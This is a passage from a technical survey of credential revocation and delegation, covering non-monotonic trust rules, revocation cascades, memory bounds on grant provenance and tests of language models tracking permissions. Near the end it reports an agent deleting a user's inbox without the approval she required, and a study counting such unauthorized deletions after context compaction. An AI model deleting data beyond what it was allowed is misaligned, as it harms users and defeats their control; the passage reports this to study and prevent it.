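Dong and Dulay reply that their system does no worse than a monotonic one, because it can give the same answer when it finds no negative evidence and can limit the damage when it finds some. This is true if the positive rules stay the same. But an owner who relies on exclusions may write more generous positive rules. A company that used to approve each code checker individually might now admit every tester, so a hidden developer credential would do more harm.

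Czenko and colleagues have the verifier collect the evidence from the issuers. They assume that each issuer stores, or can find, the complete definition of its own roles, so the verifier can ask the company for a list of its developers. The search first ignores all exclusions, which gives the largest possible membership of each role. Anyone outside that set cannot be a member, so the verifier knows which negative facts it still has to check.

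This works for the community's coordinators, who are usually available. Czenko and colleagues acknowledge that if an issuer is unreachable or a message gets lost, a missing credential proves nothing. They suggest asking the issuer to state explicitly that Alice is not a developer. Such a statement would need a date, like O's confirmations of M's grant.

Dong, Russello and Dulay (2007) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Credential Verification for Non-monotonic Trust Management Systems* that asking issuers directly about a person's credentials can also violate that person's privacy. They propose a cryptographic scheme that lets the verifier identify the relevant credentials without this intrusion.

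### Negation only in local rules

*Trust Negotiation with Nonmonotonic Access Policies* (Dung and Thang, 2004) divides a verifier's policy into rules the verifier wrote and rules it imported from others. Only the verifier's own rules may use negation. To evaluate an imported rule with negation, the verifier would need access to everything the rule's author knows, including sensitive information the author is unlikely to share.

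Dung and Thang add the condition that no negative test may depend, directly or through other rules, on a fact that the verifier expects requesters to prove. They prove that the policy is then monotonic in the requester's credentials, so a client who already has access to one service cannot lose it by presenting another credential to obtain a second service.

Their example is a server that holds sensitive hospital documents:

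Trust x **if** a recognized hospital certifies x as a doctor **and not** convicted(x)

Here, convicted(x) means that a recognized hospital has reported a conviction of x for carelessness. The server recognizes hospital H, and H vouches for hospital K, so the server recognizes K too. The server's database contains a certificate from H recording the conviction of a doctor, P. When P asks for the documents, the server finds this certificate and refuses. It does not ask for proof that P is a doctor, because nothing P could present would change the answer.

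Dung and Thang's scheme thus does not rely on the requester to supply negative evidence, but it does not guarantee that the server has that evidence. Suppose K, not H, had convicted P, and K's certificate had not reached the server. The test "not convicted" would succeed, and P could read the documents by proving that he is a doctor. P would not have hidden anything, because the scheme never required him to disclose convictions. The scheme therefore answers the objection only if the server's database is complete.

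The storage service could do the same by treating the grants from O and M as monotonic rules, keeping their revocations in its own database, and applying a local rule that refuses any chain containing a revoked grant. W could not reduce its authority by presenting more credentials. But if W blocked O's revocation notice from reaching the database, W could still export.

### Vetoes and circular rules

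In a monotonic system, a dishonest issuer can grant too much authority but cannot take away what others have granted. Negative statements give their issuers a veto over those grants. In the community of coordinators, Carol could blacklist every candidate she has not approved herself. In the hospital example, the server accepts convictions from any hospital that a recognized hospital vouches for, so a thief with K's key could lock out H's doctors.

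The usual response is to limit whose objections count. An exclusion in RT refers to a particular role, such as O.revoked, which only O can define. Priorities can also let a more trusted source overrule an objection, as Bob's report overruled Carl's. In the community, the veto is intentional because the members want unanimity. The danger is greater when a policy accepts negative statements from a group that can admit new members itself, as the recognized hospitals can.

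Negative rules can also form a circle, as they do for Ines and Karl, O's two administrators who revoked each other. Ines is an administrator unless Karl, acting as an administrator, has removed her, and Karl's status depends on Ines in the same way. The rules allow two consistent outcomes, one in which Ines stays and one in which Karl stays, and give no reason to prefer either.

Under the well-founded semantics, both memberships are undefined, and Czenko and colleagues do not count someone with undefined membership as a member. Both administrators therefore lose their authority, as they do under p2panda's rule. This is safe in that nobody gains a right from a contradiction, but it may leave O without an administrator.

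Shinren prevents such circles by forbidding policies in which a fact depends on itself. This is practical if one person writes all the rules, but Czenko and colleagues think it is unrealistic when many principals write rules independently, since none of them can see all the others' policies.

### The cost of evaluation

Li and colleagues translate their rules into an ordinary logic program, whose size can reach the cube of the original's. For a rule set of size N with no function symbols and at most v variables per rule, evaluation takes time of at most order N^(2(1+v)) without priorities and N^(2(3+v)) with them. With two variables per rule, priorities raise the bound from the sixth power of N to the tenth. These bounds exclude delegation, which raises them further. Li and colleagues argue that the worst case is unlikely because it requires almost every pair of rules to be in potential conflict,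 but they accept that only experiments can show whether the full language is practical.

Czenko and colleagues ran their community example on three existing logic engines but left the complexity of their distributed search for later work. In a distributed system, collecting the evidence may well matter more than evaluating it. A monotonic verifier can stop at the first valid chain, but a verifier that allows exclusions must also check that nothing defeats that chain.

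### A revocation must still arrive

Suppose the storage service adopts Li and colleagues' language and gives O's revocations priority over its grants. Until O's notice arrives, the service has one candidate rule for allowing W's export and none against it, so it allows the export. Under this logic a revocation defeats a grant, but the service must still receive the revocation through one of the delivery methods described earlier.

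*A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, by Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, handles one-use certificates and revocation separately. The file system uses linear logic for one-use certificates, but revocation "has no representation in the logic". Issuers record revoked certificates in a central database, which the file system checks in the same step in which it marks one-use certificates as consumed. Morgenstern and colleagues report that the database adds no significant overhead in practice. Because a revocation takes effect only when the issuer enters it in the database, a certificate that is not listed there has not been revoked. O and the storage service could use the same rule, but O's revocation would then take effect when it reached the service's database, not at noon.

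## Which other grants fall when one is revoked

When the storage service receives O's revocation of M's grant, it still has to work out which other grants are affected, because M has passed the right on to W, and W may have passed it on again. A *cascade* is the removal of grants that depended on a revoked grant. It can interrupt legitimate work by removing authority that had independent support, which is called *over-revocation*. It can also leave authority in place after its support has gone. This is *under-revocation*, a security failure.

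### As if the grant had never been made

In System R, a relational database developed at IBM in the 1970s, whoever creates a table holds every right to it. The creator can grant these rights to others, with or without permission to pass them on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defines revocation by its result. Suppose users make the grants G₁, …, Gₙ in that order and someone then revokes Gᵢ. The system must end in the state it would have reached if Gᵢ had never occurred. It must therefore also remove any later grant that would have failed without Gᵢ.

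One might let M's own grants stand for as long as M still holds the right from somebody. This fails when grants form a loop. Suppose V is another worker agent, and the grants are:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | O to M |
| 09:30 | M to W |
| 10:00 | W to M |
| 10:30 | M to V |

O revokes M's grant at noon. M still holds a grant from W, and W holds one from M, so under the simple rule all three agents would keep access even though no remaining grant connects them to O.

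Griffiths and Wade use timestamps to prevent this. When a principal loses a grant, the system finds the earliest grant of the right that the principal still holds and may pass on. It then revokes everything the principal granted before that time, and repeats the procedure for each recipient:

1. M's earliest remaining grant is W's, from 10:00. M's grant to W dates from 09:30, so the system removes it. M's grant to V dates from 10:30 and stays for now.
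2. W has no grants left, so the system removes W's grant to M.
3. M now has no grants left either, so the system removes M's grant to V.

The method makes W's access depend on the order of other people's grants. Suppose Ines and Karl, O's administrators, can both pass on the right. Ines grants it to M at 09:00, M grants it to W at 09:30, and Ines revokes her grant at noon. If Karl also granted the right to M at 09:15, W keeps it, because M would have held the right at 09:30 even without Ines's grant. If Karl granted it at 10:00 instead, W loses the right, because M would not have held it at 09:30 without Ines's grant. M keeps the right in both cases. Griffiths and Wade found this dependence on timing unattractive, but acceptable if the revoker doesn't mind whether W keeps the right.

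### Fagin's correction

If M granted the same right to W twice, System R kept the earlier time and ignored the later grant. Ronald Fagin showed in *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) that this could deny users a right they should have.

Suppose Karl grants the right to M at 10:00, and M grants it to W again at 10:30 so that W no longer depends on Ines. The system still records only M's 09:30 grant to W. When Ines revokes her grant at noon, the earliest remaining grant to M dates from 10:00, later than the recorded grant to W, so W loses access. But W should keep the right, because M's 10:30 grant would have succeeded if Ines had never made hers.

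Keeping only the later time would cause a different error. If W had passed the right on at 10:00, W would seem to have done so before receiving it from M, and the system might remove the grant W made when someone else revoked a grant to W. Fagin allowed several grants between the same two users, each with its own time, and proved the modified mechanism correct. A correct cascade can therefore depend on a grant that changed nobody's access when M made it.

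### Control over what recipients pass on

O may have given M the right only so that M could give it to W. If Karl has also granted M the right, W may keep its access after O revokes. O can't predict this because it can't see who else has granted M the right. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label their grants. O could label its grant to M, and M could pass the right to W under the same label. If O then revoked its grant, M's labelled grant to W would fall too, even if M still held the right from Karl.

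The cascade also extends to *views*, virtual tables that the database computes from other tables. If M defined a view of monthly totals and then lost all its rights to the sales table, System R would delete the view and revoke every grant of it. The cascade doesn't extend to copies, and Griffiths and Wade don't try to stop authorized users from copying data into tables that others can read.

According to Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, the grant and revoke mechanism remained essentially unchanged in later databases. However, owners have gained some alternatives to the full cascade. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a revocation that does not cascade. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe SQL's RESTRICT option, under which a revocation fails if the recipient has passed the right on. O then learns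 that W would be affected, but M can block such a revocation by delegating to anyone.

### Propagation, dominance and resilience

Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera (2001), in *Revocations – a classification*, organized these choices along three dimensions. Suppose O revokes M's grant at noon, M has delegated to W, and Ines, whose authority comes from O, has also granted the right to M. Each row of the table changes one choice and ignores the others:

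| Dimension | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | local | W keeps the right it received from M |
| | global | W loses that right if M does |
| Dominance | weak | M keeps the right it received from Ines |
| | strong | M loses that right too, because Ines depends on O |
| Resilience | delete | Karl can grant M the right again at 12:05 |
| | negative | a standing denial blocks Karl's new grant |

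Two choices in each dimension give eight revocation schemes. The suitable one depends on why O is revoking. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) suggests a local revocation for an employee who moves to another job, since the employee's earlier decisions may still be sound. If the employee abused the right, those decisions are suspect too, and a global revocation makes more sense. A local revocation breaks W's chain back to O, so the system adds a direct grant from O to W.

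Whether a revocation dominates another grant depends on whether that grant's issuer gets its authority from the revoker. If M strongly revokes W's right, a direct grant from O to W survives because O's authority doesn't come from M.

The dimensions are not fully independent. A weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place, while a negative one is supposed to override them, so Cramer and Casini reject the combination as contradictory. *Revocation in the privilege calculus*, which applies the classification to signed certificates that create and delegate authority, finds that resilience does not apply in that setting.

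### Errors in the graph rules

Cramer and Casini found that some of the 2001 definitions remove too much. Suppose O has granted the right directly to both M and W, and will make a strong, global deletion of M's right at noon. If M delegates the right to W at 11:59, W loses all access at noon, including the access O gave it directly. An attempt to delegate at 12:01 would come too late to affect W. An agent that expects to lose its authority could therefore make W lose access too by granting W a right that W already has.

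Deletion can also make a bad revocation permanent. Suppose O has granted M the right and has authorized Karl to make strong revocations. Karl deletes M's grant. O later finds that Karl was untrustworthy and revokes his authority, but somebody must still issue M a new grant. Cramer and Casini instead represent Karl's revocation as a denial that depends on his authority, so M regains access when Karl loses that authority.

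To find such errors systematically, Cramer and Casini state four conditions that any set of revocation rules should satisfy:

- A local revocation changes access only for its target.
- If the latest action is a revocation, its resilience makes no difference yet.
- A revocation gives nobody new access unless it removes someone's right to make strong revocations.
- The order of two actions matters only where the meaning of the revocation requires it. The order of two grants never matters.

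The 2001 rules fail the condition on order, and the version of them in which denials take precedence also fails the condition on resilience. *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (2015), also led by Cramer, derived revocation rules from principals' reasons for delegating and revoking. Its rules fail only the condition on order, and only for some local revocations. Cramer and Casini describe a modified framework that meets all four conditions. Griffiths and Wade's mechanism would also fail the condition on order, since W's access can depend on whether Karl's grant to M came before or after M's grant to W.

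### Denials that fail together

Errors in the opposite direction can leave access in place that everyone involved meant to remove. Suppose M received its authority from both Ines and Karl:

```
O -> Ines -> M -> W
O -> Karl -> M -> W

Ines denies W
Karl denies W
```

Under the 2001 definition, a strong denial by Ines cancels M's grant to W only if M depends on Ines, meaning every chain from O to M goes through her. M also has a chain through Karl, so Ines's denial has no effect on M's grant. Karl's denial has no effect either, because M has a chain through Ines. W keeps its access, although every chain leading to W includes someone who has denied it that access.

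*Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues) identifies this as a security threat. It finds the same threat in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues), which gives a logical version of the classification and corrects some of the classification's other errors.

A safer rule gives W access only if there is a chain from O to W in which no member has denied a later member. Neither chain in the example passes this test. But deciding whether such a chain exists is NP-complete, as the title of their paper states. An ordinary graph search only has to record which principals it has reached. Under the safer rule, it must also record how it reached M, because Ines and Karl may have denied different agents further along. The number of possible chains can grow exponentially.

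Cramer and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable under certain restrictions. If chains contain at most m grants, solving it for n principals takes time at most of order nᵐ. If the principals form a strict hierarchy, with one superior each, quadratic time is enough. The problem is hard because denials can override other people's grants. Finding who still has a path after O deletes a grant is still an ordinary graph search.

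### Whether the reason for a revocation matters

Suppose Ines and Karl have each issued a credential for M's key, and Ines revokes hers. Should the storage service still accept Karl's?

Fox and LaMacchia (1998), in *Certificate Revocation*, explored several possible meanings of a revocation. In their view, as Li and Feigenbaum present it, the answer depends on Ines's reason:

| Ines's reason | Fox and LaMacchia on Karl's credential | Li and Feigenbaum on Karl's credential |
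|---|---|---|
| A thief has M's private key | invalid | valid |
| What the credential states about M is no longer true | invalid if it states the same thing | valid |
| Ines no longer wants to vouch for M | valid | valid |

Li and Feigenbaum maintain that a revocation should cancel one certificate and do nothing else. Otherwise, before relying on Karl's credential, the service would have to find every related credential that anyone had issued and check that nobody had revoked one of them for a reason that affected Karl's. The service already needs recent evidence about each credential in the chain, and it would then have to collect much more.

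Li and Feigenbaum also object that the broader reading would give every issuer a veto. Someone who wanted to stop M could issue a credential for M's key and then revoke it, claiming that a thief had the key. This would invalidate Karl's credential even though Karl had never agreed to share the decision. They say that if the service wants confirmation from two sources, its policy should explicitly require it.

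Li and Feigenbaum's rule is convincing when Ines has merely changed her mind, since Fox and LaMacchia would reach the same result. It is less convincing when a thief has the key, because the thief can keep using Karl's credential until Karl hears of the theft and revokes it. Li and Feigenbaum agree that it is desirable to revoke everything concerning a stolen key, but they want the issuers to arrange this among themselves, so that the verifier sees only the resulting cancellations.

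Separate instructions for a change of mind and a stolen key would make this easier. A change of mind removes only the arrow from Ines to M in the delegation graph, while a stolen key discredits the whole node M, including the delegations that leave it. A thief with M's key can sign a new delegation and date it 10:00, so the service can't use the date to tell it from an honest one. W then needs a new grant unless it has authority from someone other than M. A report of theft signed with M's own key, like Rivest's "suicide note", would also limit the veto, because an unrelated issuer could not produce it.

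### Removing exactly what depended on one grant

*VERA*, the 2026 preprint on agents that work across organizations, gives a rule for withdrawing a single delegation. Like *ResidualAuth*, it counts a principal as authorized if some path of grants leads to it from a root. Let reach(G) be the set of principals that have such a path in graph G. Revoking a grant e should then remove the authority of

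reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". These are the principals that had a path before the revocation and have none afterwards, or equivalently those for which every path used e. Two searches of the graph are enough to find them, in time proportional to the number of principals and grants.

In the storage example, this rule gives the right answer for W with or without a direct grant from O. The order of grants does not affect the result, so when Ines revokes her grant to M and Karl's remains, W keeps its access whether Karl made his grant at 09:15 or 10:00.

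Griffiths and Wade's 1976 rule therefore treats M's grant to W as an act, which is valid only if M had authority from someone other than Ines to perform it at 09:30. *VERA*'s rule treats the grant as a standing permission, which works whenever M has authority from anyone. O may prefer either rule, but an administrator needs to know which one the system uses.

*VERA* compares its rule with two common shortcuts. The *tree cascade* revokes the recipient of the withdrawn grant and everyone below it. Suppose the root has authorized A and B, both have authorized C, and C has authorized D:

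```
root -> A -> C -> D
root -> B -> C
```

If A withdraws its grant to C, both C and D should keep their authority because they still have a path through B. The tree cascade revokes both, an over-revocation of two. The cascade is exact only when no agent below the withdrawn grant has another source of authority.

The other shortcut limits the cascade to one organization, because its administrators can see and change only their own records. Suppose the only chain is root to A to C to D, and only D belongs to a different organization. When A withdraws its grant to C, both C and D should lose authority. The limited cascade stops at the organization's boundary and fails to revoke D's authority.

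### Revoking several grants together

In the first of *VERA*'s graphs, A and B might withdraw their grants to C at the same time, perhaps because their organization is closing the project. C and D should then lose authority. But if the system checks each withdrawal separately, A's appears to affect nobody because B's grant remains, and B's appears to affect nobody because A's remains. Combining the two empty results leaves C and D active.

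The correct calculation removes the whole set R of revoked grants at once:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

A system can also handle the withdrawals one after another, as long as it deletes A's grant before working out the effect of B's. The error occurs when it checks each withdrawal against the original graph, as two servers working in parallel might. Ines's and Karl's denials of W fail for much the same reason, since each leaves open a path that the other was meant to close.

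*VERA* tests this on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, many of which have more than one source of authority. It samples 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent and combines the results calculated separately for each grant. In the average graph, the combined results miss at least one agent in 21.25 percent of cases. They miss 0.24 agents per case on average, and five at most.

### Tests on agent workflows

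The main experiment in *VERA* uses LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. It runs 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for 500 runs. Eighteen of the combinations are variants of a customer-support workflow, and the other seven come from separate workflow families. When one agent calls another, the software records a signed delegation if the event identifies both agents, their organizations and the permission involved. The 500 runs produce 2,000 delegations.

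In 13 of the 25 combinations, some agent received authority from more than one source, and in eight, agents from different organizations shared another agent. The experiment then withdraws delegations one at a time, 1,960 in all, and compares the methods:

| Method | Exact results |
|---|---|
| *VERA*'s rule | 100% |
| Checking every credential again with the complete graph | 100% |
| Cascade within one organization | 49.0% |
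| Tree cascade | 35.7% |

In 320 selected cases, the agent that lost a delegation had another source of authority. *VERA*'s rule preserved all 320 agents, and the tree cascade preserved none. The cascade limited to one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organizational boundary.

*VERA*'s rule also defines the correct answer, so its perfect score shows only that the software implements the rule, not that the owners of real workflows would want it. The 20 repetitions are deterministic, so they add little evidence about how often agents share sources of authority. For that question, *VERA* treats the 25 combinations as its sample. On average, the tree cascade removed too much for 46.9 percent of the delegations in a combination (95 percent confidence interval: 29.3 to 64.8 percent).

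The tree cascade did worse on larger random graphs. *VERA* generates graphs of 100 to 2,000 agents in which new agents tend to attach to those that already have many connections. The tree cascade over-revoked in every sampled case, removing from an average of 5.9 agents in the smallest, sparsest graphs to 79.7 in the largest, densest ones. In another 200 random graphs, it over-revoked for 63.5 to 100 percent of the chosen grants, depending on the selection method. *VERA* describes the generated graphs as stress tests, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in practice.

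*VERA* extracts 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contain an agent or step with more than one predecessor. Only the 18 graphs without loops were suitable for the revocation test, because the rule's acyclic model cannot represent loops directly. The tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9 percent of the arrows in those 18. An arrow shows that one step can follow another, which is not necessarily a grant of authority, so this is weak evidence of how real delegations overlap.

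### Checking a cascade without the whole graph

The storage service may not hold the whole delegation graph, especially when agents belong to several organizations, and it shouldn't have to trust whoever reports that W has lost authority. *VERA* therefore attaches a proof to each revocation. The proof divides everyone who previously had authority into survivors and those who have lost it. The service checks that:

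1. every survivor has an unrevoked chain of signed grants from a root;
2. everyone in the other group has a complete list of the grants it accepted, signed by its own organization, and any unrevoked grant on the list comes from another member of that group;
3. the groups do not overlap, and together they match a signed list of everyone who had authority before.

A valid chain from a root to an agent in the losing group would have to include a grant from outside the group to an agent inside it. The signed lists show that no such unrevoked grant exists. If the lists could omit grants, someone could hide O's direct grant to W and make W appear to have lost its authority. In the LangGraph experiment, the prototype rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a grant.

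For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about two milliseconds. Checking the proof took just under half a second, most of it spent verifying signatures. The proof was 69 percent of the size of the full signed graph, so it reduces the information disclosed by less than a third.

The guarantee fails if an organization signs a false list of the grants its agents have accepted. It also covers only the revocations that the service has received, because *VERA* leaves delivering them to other systems.

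The rule also does not cover joint approval. Suppose the storage service allows W to export only if both M and Ines have authorized it, and Ines withdraws. W should lose the right, but *VERA*'s rule would leave W active because a path through M still exists. *VERA* states that such policies need a different calculation but does not test one. A natural extension would keep the subtraction and replace reach(G) with the set of principals that the policy authorizes given the grants in G. For a policy written in KeyNote, the service would evaluate each request with and without the revoked grant.

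## What a system must remember to revoke correctly

*VERA*'s calculation starts from the whole delegation graph. A service might prefer to keep something smaller, such as a list of who may export at the moment. But the two versions of the O, M and W example have the same list at 11:00:

```
Without a direct grant:   O -> M,  M -> W
With a direct grant:      O -> M,  M -> W,  O -> W
```

A fuller record of who can reach whom through grants is also the same in both cases, but when O revokes M's grant at noon, this should stop W only in the first.

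The missing information is who granted the right directly to whom, which Choi and colleagues call *grant provenance*. They prove how much of it a system needs and test whether language models can keep track of it.

### Histories that a system may treat alike

In this model, the root and anyone with a path of grants from the root may use the right, grant it to others, and revoke their own grants. Repeating a grant or revoking one that doesn't exist has no effect.

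Two histories have the same *residual authorization state* if every possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both histories or after neither. For example, the order in which O granted the right to M and V doesn't affect the state. The two cases above have different residual states, because "O revokes M's grant, then W exports" is valid only if W has the direct grant. The states depend on the revocation rule. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, a system would also have to remember the order of some grants.

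A monitor that never makes a mistake needs exactly one memory state for each residual state. If two histories have different residual states, some later sequence is valid after only one of them. A monitor that stored both histories as the same memory state would treat that sequence identically in both cases and be wrong in one. By this standard argument from automata theory, a system that must distinguish K residual states needs log₂ K bits, rounded up.

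### Memory without revocation

If nobody can revoke anything, the system only has to remember a list of authorized principals. An export or grant is valid if the principal making it is on the list, and a valid grant adds its recipient. Since names are never removed, the system needs one bit for each principal and right, or rN bits for r independent rights and N principals besides the root.

This saving depends on the service refusing grants from anyone who doesn't yet have the right. In a credential system, M may sign W's credential before O signs M's, and the chain works once both exist. The service must therefore store M's grant to W even before the grant gives W any rights.

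Computer scientists have studied this problem for programs that read a graph's arrows one at a time and can't store them all. *Lower bounds for testing digraph connectivity with one-pass streaming algorithms* (2014) proves that a program reading the arrows once needs memory proportional to their number to decide whether one point leads to all the others. *Near-Quadratic Lower Bounds for Two-Pass Graph Streaming Algorithms* (2020) shows that reading them twice helps little in the worst case. A service that accepts credentials in any order may therefore need to keep the direct grants even if nobody ever revokes one.

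### Memory with revocation

Each of the N principals could receive a grant from the root or from any of the other N − 1, so there are N² possible grants of each right. Choi and colleagues prove that a system with r rights and unrestricted revocation needs on the order of rN² bits. This holds whether a cascade deletes the grants issued by principals who have lost authority or those grants stay on record and take effect again when their issuers regain authority.

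Limiting how many principals may grant a right to the same recipient reduces the requirement. With at most Δ grantors per recipient, it is on the order of rNΔ log₂(eN/Δ) bits, where e is about 2.718. For a single right, the numbers are:

| Rule | States for 3 agents | Bits for 3 agents | Bits for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Cascade, one grantor per recipient | 29 | 5 | about 660 |
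| Cascade, any number of grantors | 332 | 9 | 10,000 |
| Inactive grants stay on record | 512 | 9 | 10,000 |

(The proofs add one more state because their monitor rejects everything after an invalid operation. A service that refuses a request and carries on doesn't need it.)

Ten thousand bits is only 1,250 bytes, so saving space is rarely a reason to discard grants. A system that doesn't record the direct grants will fail to revoke correctly, however much space it has.

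Allowing each holder only one grantor for a right saves memory by ruling out backup grants. If W already has the right from M, the system refuses O's direct grant, and W loses access when M does. Vault, a program for managing passwords and tokens, has a similar structure. Choi and colleagues note that revoking a parent token normally revokes its children, while "orphan" tokens have no parent.

### Eight histories with the same reachability

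To prove how much reachability leaves out, Choi and colleagues start with a chain of grants and add shortcuts. With three agents, the chain is O to M to W to V, and there are three possible shortcuts: O to W, O to V, and M to V. None of them changes who can reach whom, because the chain already leads from each principal to all the later ones. Each shortcut may be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 graphs with the same reachability.

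For each shortcut, there is a sequence of revocations that reveals whether it exists:

| Shortcut | Revocations | Request that succeeds only with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| O to W | M revokes its grant to W | W exports |
| O to V | M and W revoke their grants to V | V exports |
| M to V | O and W revoke their grants to V | V exports |

The revocations are valid because the chain still gives their issuers authority. Any two of the eight graphs differ in at least one shortcut, and testing that shortcut gives opposite results for the two graphs. The system must therefore remember three bits of information beyond reachability. With N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, or 4,950 for 100 agents.

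Keeping each agent's current chain isn't enough either. Suppose O has granted a right to M, W and V, and V may also have granted it to M. W's only chain is the direct grant from O. If O revokes its grants to W and M, and M then tries to grant the right to W, the attempt succeeds only if V granted the right to M, which W's earlier chain doesn't record.

A system that tolerates some errors can remember less, but there is a limit here too. Suppose each of m shortcuts is present with probability one half, and somebody chooses one to test at random after the system has fixed its memory. If the memory contains b bits of information about the shortcuts, with b no greater than m, the error rate p is at least the value between 0 and ½ that satisfies

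−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 1 − b/m

With half the information, the system errs at least 11 percent of the time. With 90 percent, it errs at least 1.3 percent of the time, and with reachability alone it can do no better than guess. Going back to the original records can lower these limits, but further reasoning about the same memory can't.

The information these bounds require can be in a database or a file, as long as the program that makes the decision can read it. The bounds therefore don't apply to a model's context length (how much text it can take in at once) or its internal representations. A limit in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, also can't be converted directly into b.

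The proofs are in a preprint, and Choi and colleagues state that AI tools helped draft them. The researchers reviewed the results and ran all 21,300 shortcut tests for two to five agents by computer, and none failed. Their model leaves out denials, groups and joint approval, and assumes that permission to use a right includes permission to delegate it.

### Testing models on matched pairs

The experiments use pairs of short histories, or *episodes*, that differ only in where a grant came from. In one pair, an administrator lets a manager post in a channel, and the manager gives an agent the same permission. The agent then receives a second grant, which comes from the administrator in one episode and from the manager in the other. After 27 messages reporting no change, the administrator revokes the manager's permission and the agent asks to post. The correct answer is "allow" if the second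 grant came from the administrator and "refuse" if it came from the manager.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both episodes correctly. A model that always refuses is right in half the episodes but gets credit for no pairs, and one that answers by independent coin flips would get credit for a quarter of them on average.

Four models with publicly available weights were each tested on 16 pairs under three conditions. In the first row of the table, they received an automatic extract of the history, limited to 256 tokens. The other rows add either a placebo answer, which looked like an authorization check but ignored the grants, or a correct decision from a trusted ledger.

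| Input | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract only | 0/16 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 2/16 |
| Extract and placebo | 0/16 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 0/16 |
| Extract and trusted decision | 16/16 | 16/16 | 16/16 | 15/16 |

The last row shows only that the models could follow the trusted decision, because that decision is the answer. The models also have to request that decision. In another test with 32 pairs, Qwen completed all 32 with its reasoning mode off but only 12 with it on. With reasoning on, it consulted the ledger in only 24 of 64 episodes, and it answered correctly in all 24.

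GPT-5.6 judged 32 pairs of episodes from either the full history or the extract, without a trusted decision. With the full history, it answered 62 of 64 episodes correctly and completed 30 pairs. In both errors, it refused a request it should have allowed. With the extract, it answered 32 of 64 episodes correctly and completed no pairs. The two extracts in every pair were identical, so the failure came from missing information and a better model would have had the same problem.

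A complete history is not always enough. When the four open models had to answer immediately after reading a full transcript, they completed between 0 and 3 of 128 pairs. In a different test, with a structured history and room to write out their analysis, three of them completed 30 to 32 of 32 pairs and Mistral Small completed 10. The tests differ in too many ways to show which change helped.

### Memories that models write themselves

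An agent on a long task has to update its record before it knows which grant O will revoke. To test this, Choi and colleagues gave 64 events, in batches of eight, to Qwen and Gemma. After each batch, the model rewrote its list of grants in at most 1,024 tokens, and it then saw only this list and the next batch. At the end, it received one more revocation and had to decide one request.

An alternative grant could have ended earlier through direct revocation, a cascade or expiry, and there were 32 pairs for each. A correct list always fitted within the limit. A separate program also checked the models' final lists by applying four possible revocations to each. The last column counts the pairs in which both lists passed all four checks.

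| Model | How earlier grants ended | Correct from own list | Correct from full history | Correct from exact list | Own lists passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | revocation | 24 | 29 | 32 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6 | cascade | 19 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6 | expiry | 14 | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | revocation | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 | cascade | 18 | 28 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | expiry | 15 | 31 | 29 | 30 |

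In total, Qwen completed 57 of 96 pairs from its own lists and 94 from exact ones, while Gemma completed 61 and 88. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which described the exact lists as complete and warned that the models' own lists might not be.

The models failed in different ways. In the cascade cases, Gemma often kept a grant but left out the grant it depended on, so the program rejected the list. When the program skipped the faulty entries instead, the remaining grants passed in 31 of the 32 pairs. In the expiry cases, Gemma's lists passed in 30 pairs, meaning they contained the information it needed, but it answered only 15 of those pairs correctly.

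An earlier, stricter test also required every grant on a list to still be in effect. Across 128 pairs, Gemma's lists met this standard in one pair, and the other three models' lists met it in none.

All these episodes came from a generator with a few fixed patterns, and the samples were small. They show how models can fail at this task, but not how often agents would fail in real use.

### Checking the action instead of the answer

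A service can also check each proposed action against a trusted ledger just before carrying it out. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen on 128 episodes with this check and 128 without it. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it.

The gate did not improve the model's decisions. Qwen completed no pairs in either set, and a gate can't carry out a permitted action that the model has wrongly declined. The gate also needs the same grant provenance as any other monitor, so it only moves the memory requirement from the model to the ledger. The experiment didn't test a ledger that was missing a revocation.

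### Agents that summarize their own history

Long-running agents regularly discard parts of their history. When the text of a task becomes too long for the model, the agent replaces it with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. In her account, which Willison quotes on his weblog, the size of the inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction.

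*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured this with a similar inbox task. None of 100 sessions included an unauthorized deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. In records of real users' sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped rules about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

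One remedy is to store an unchanged copy of such instructions separately. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this preserved most user constraints in a test where ordinary compaction kept an average of 17 percent.

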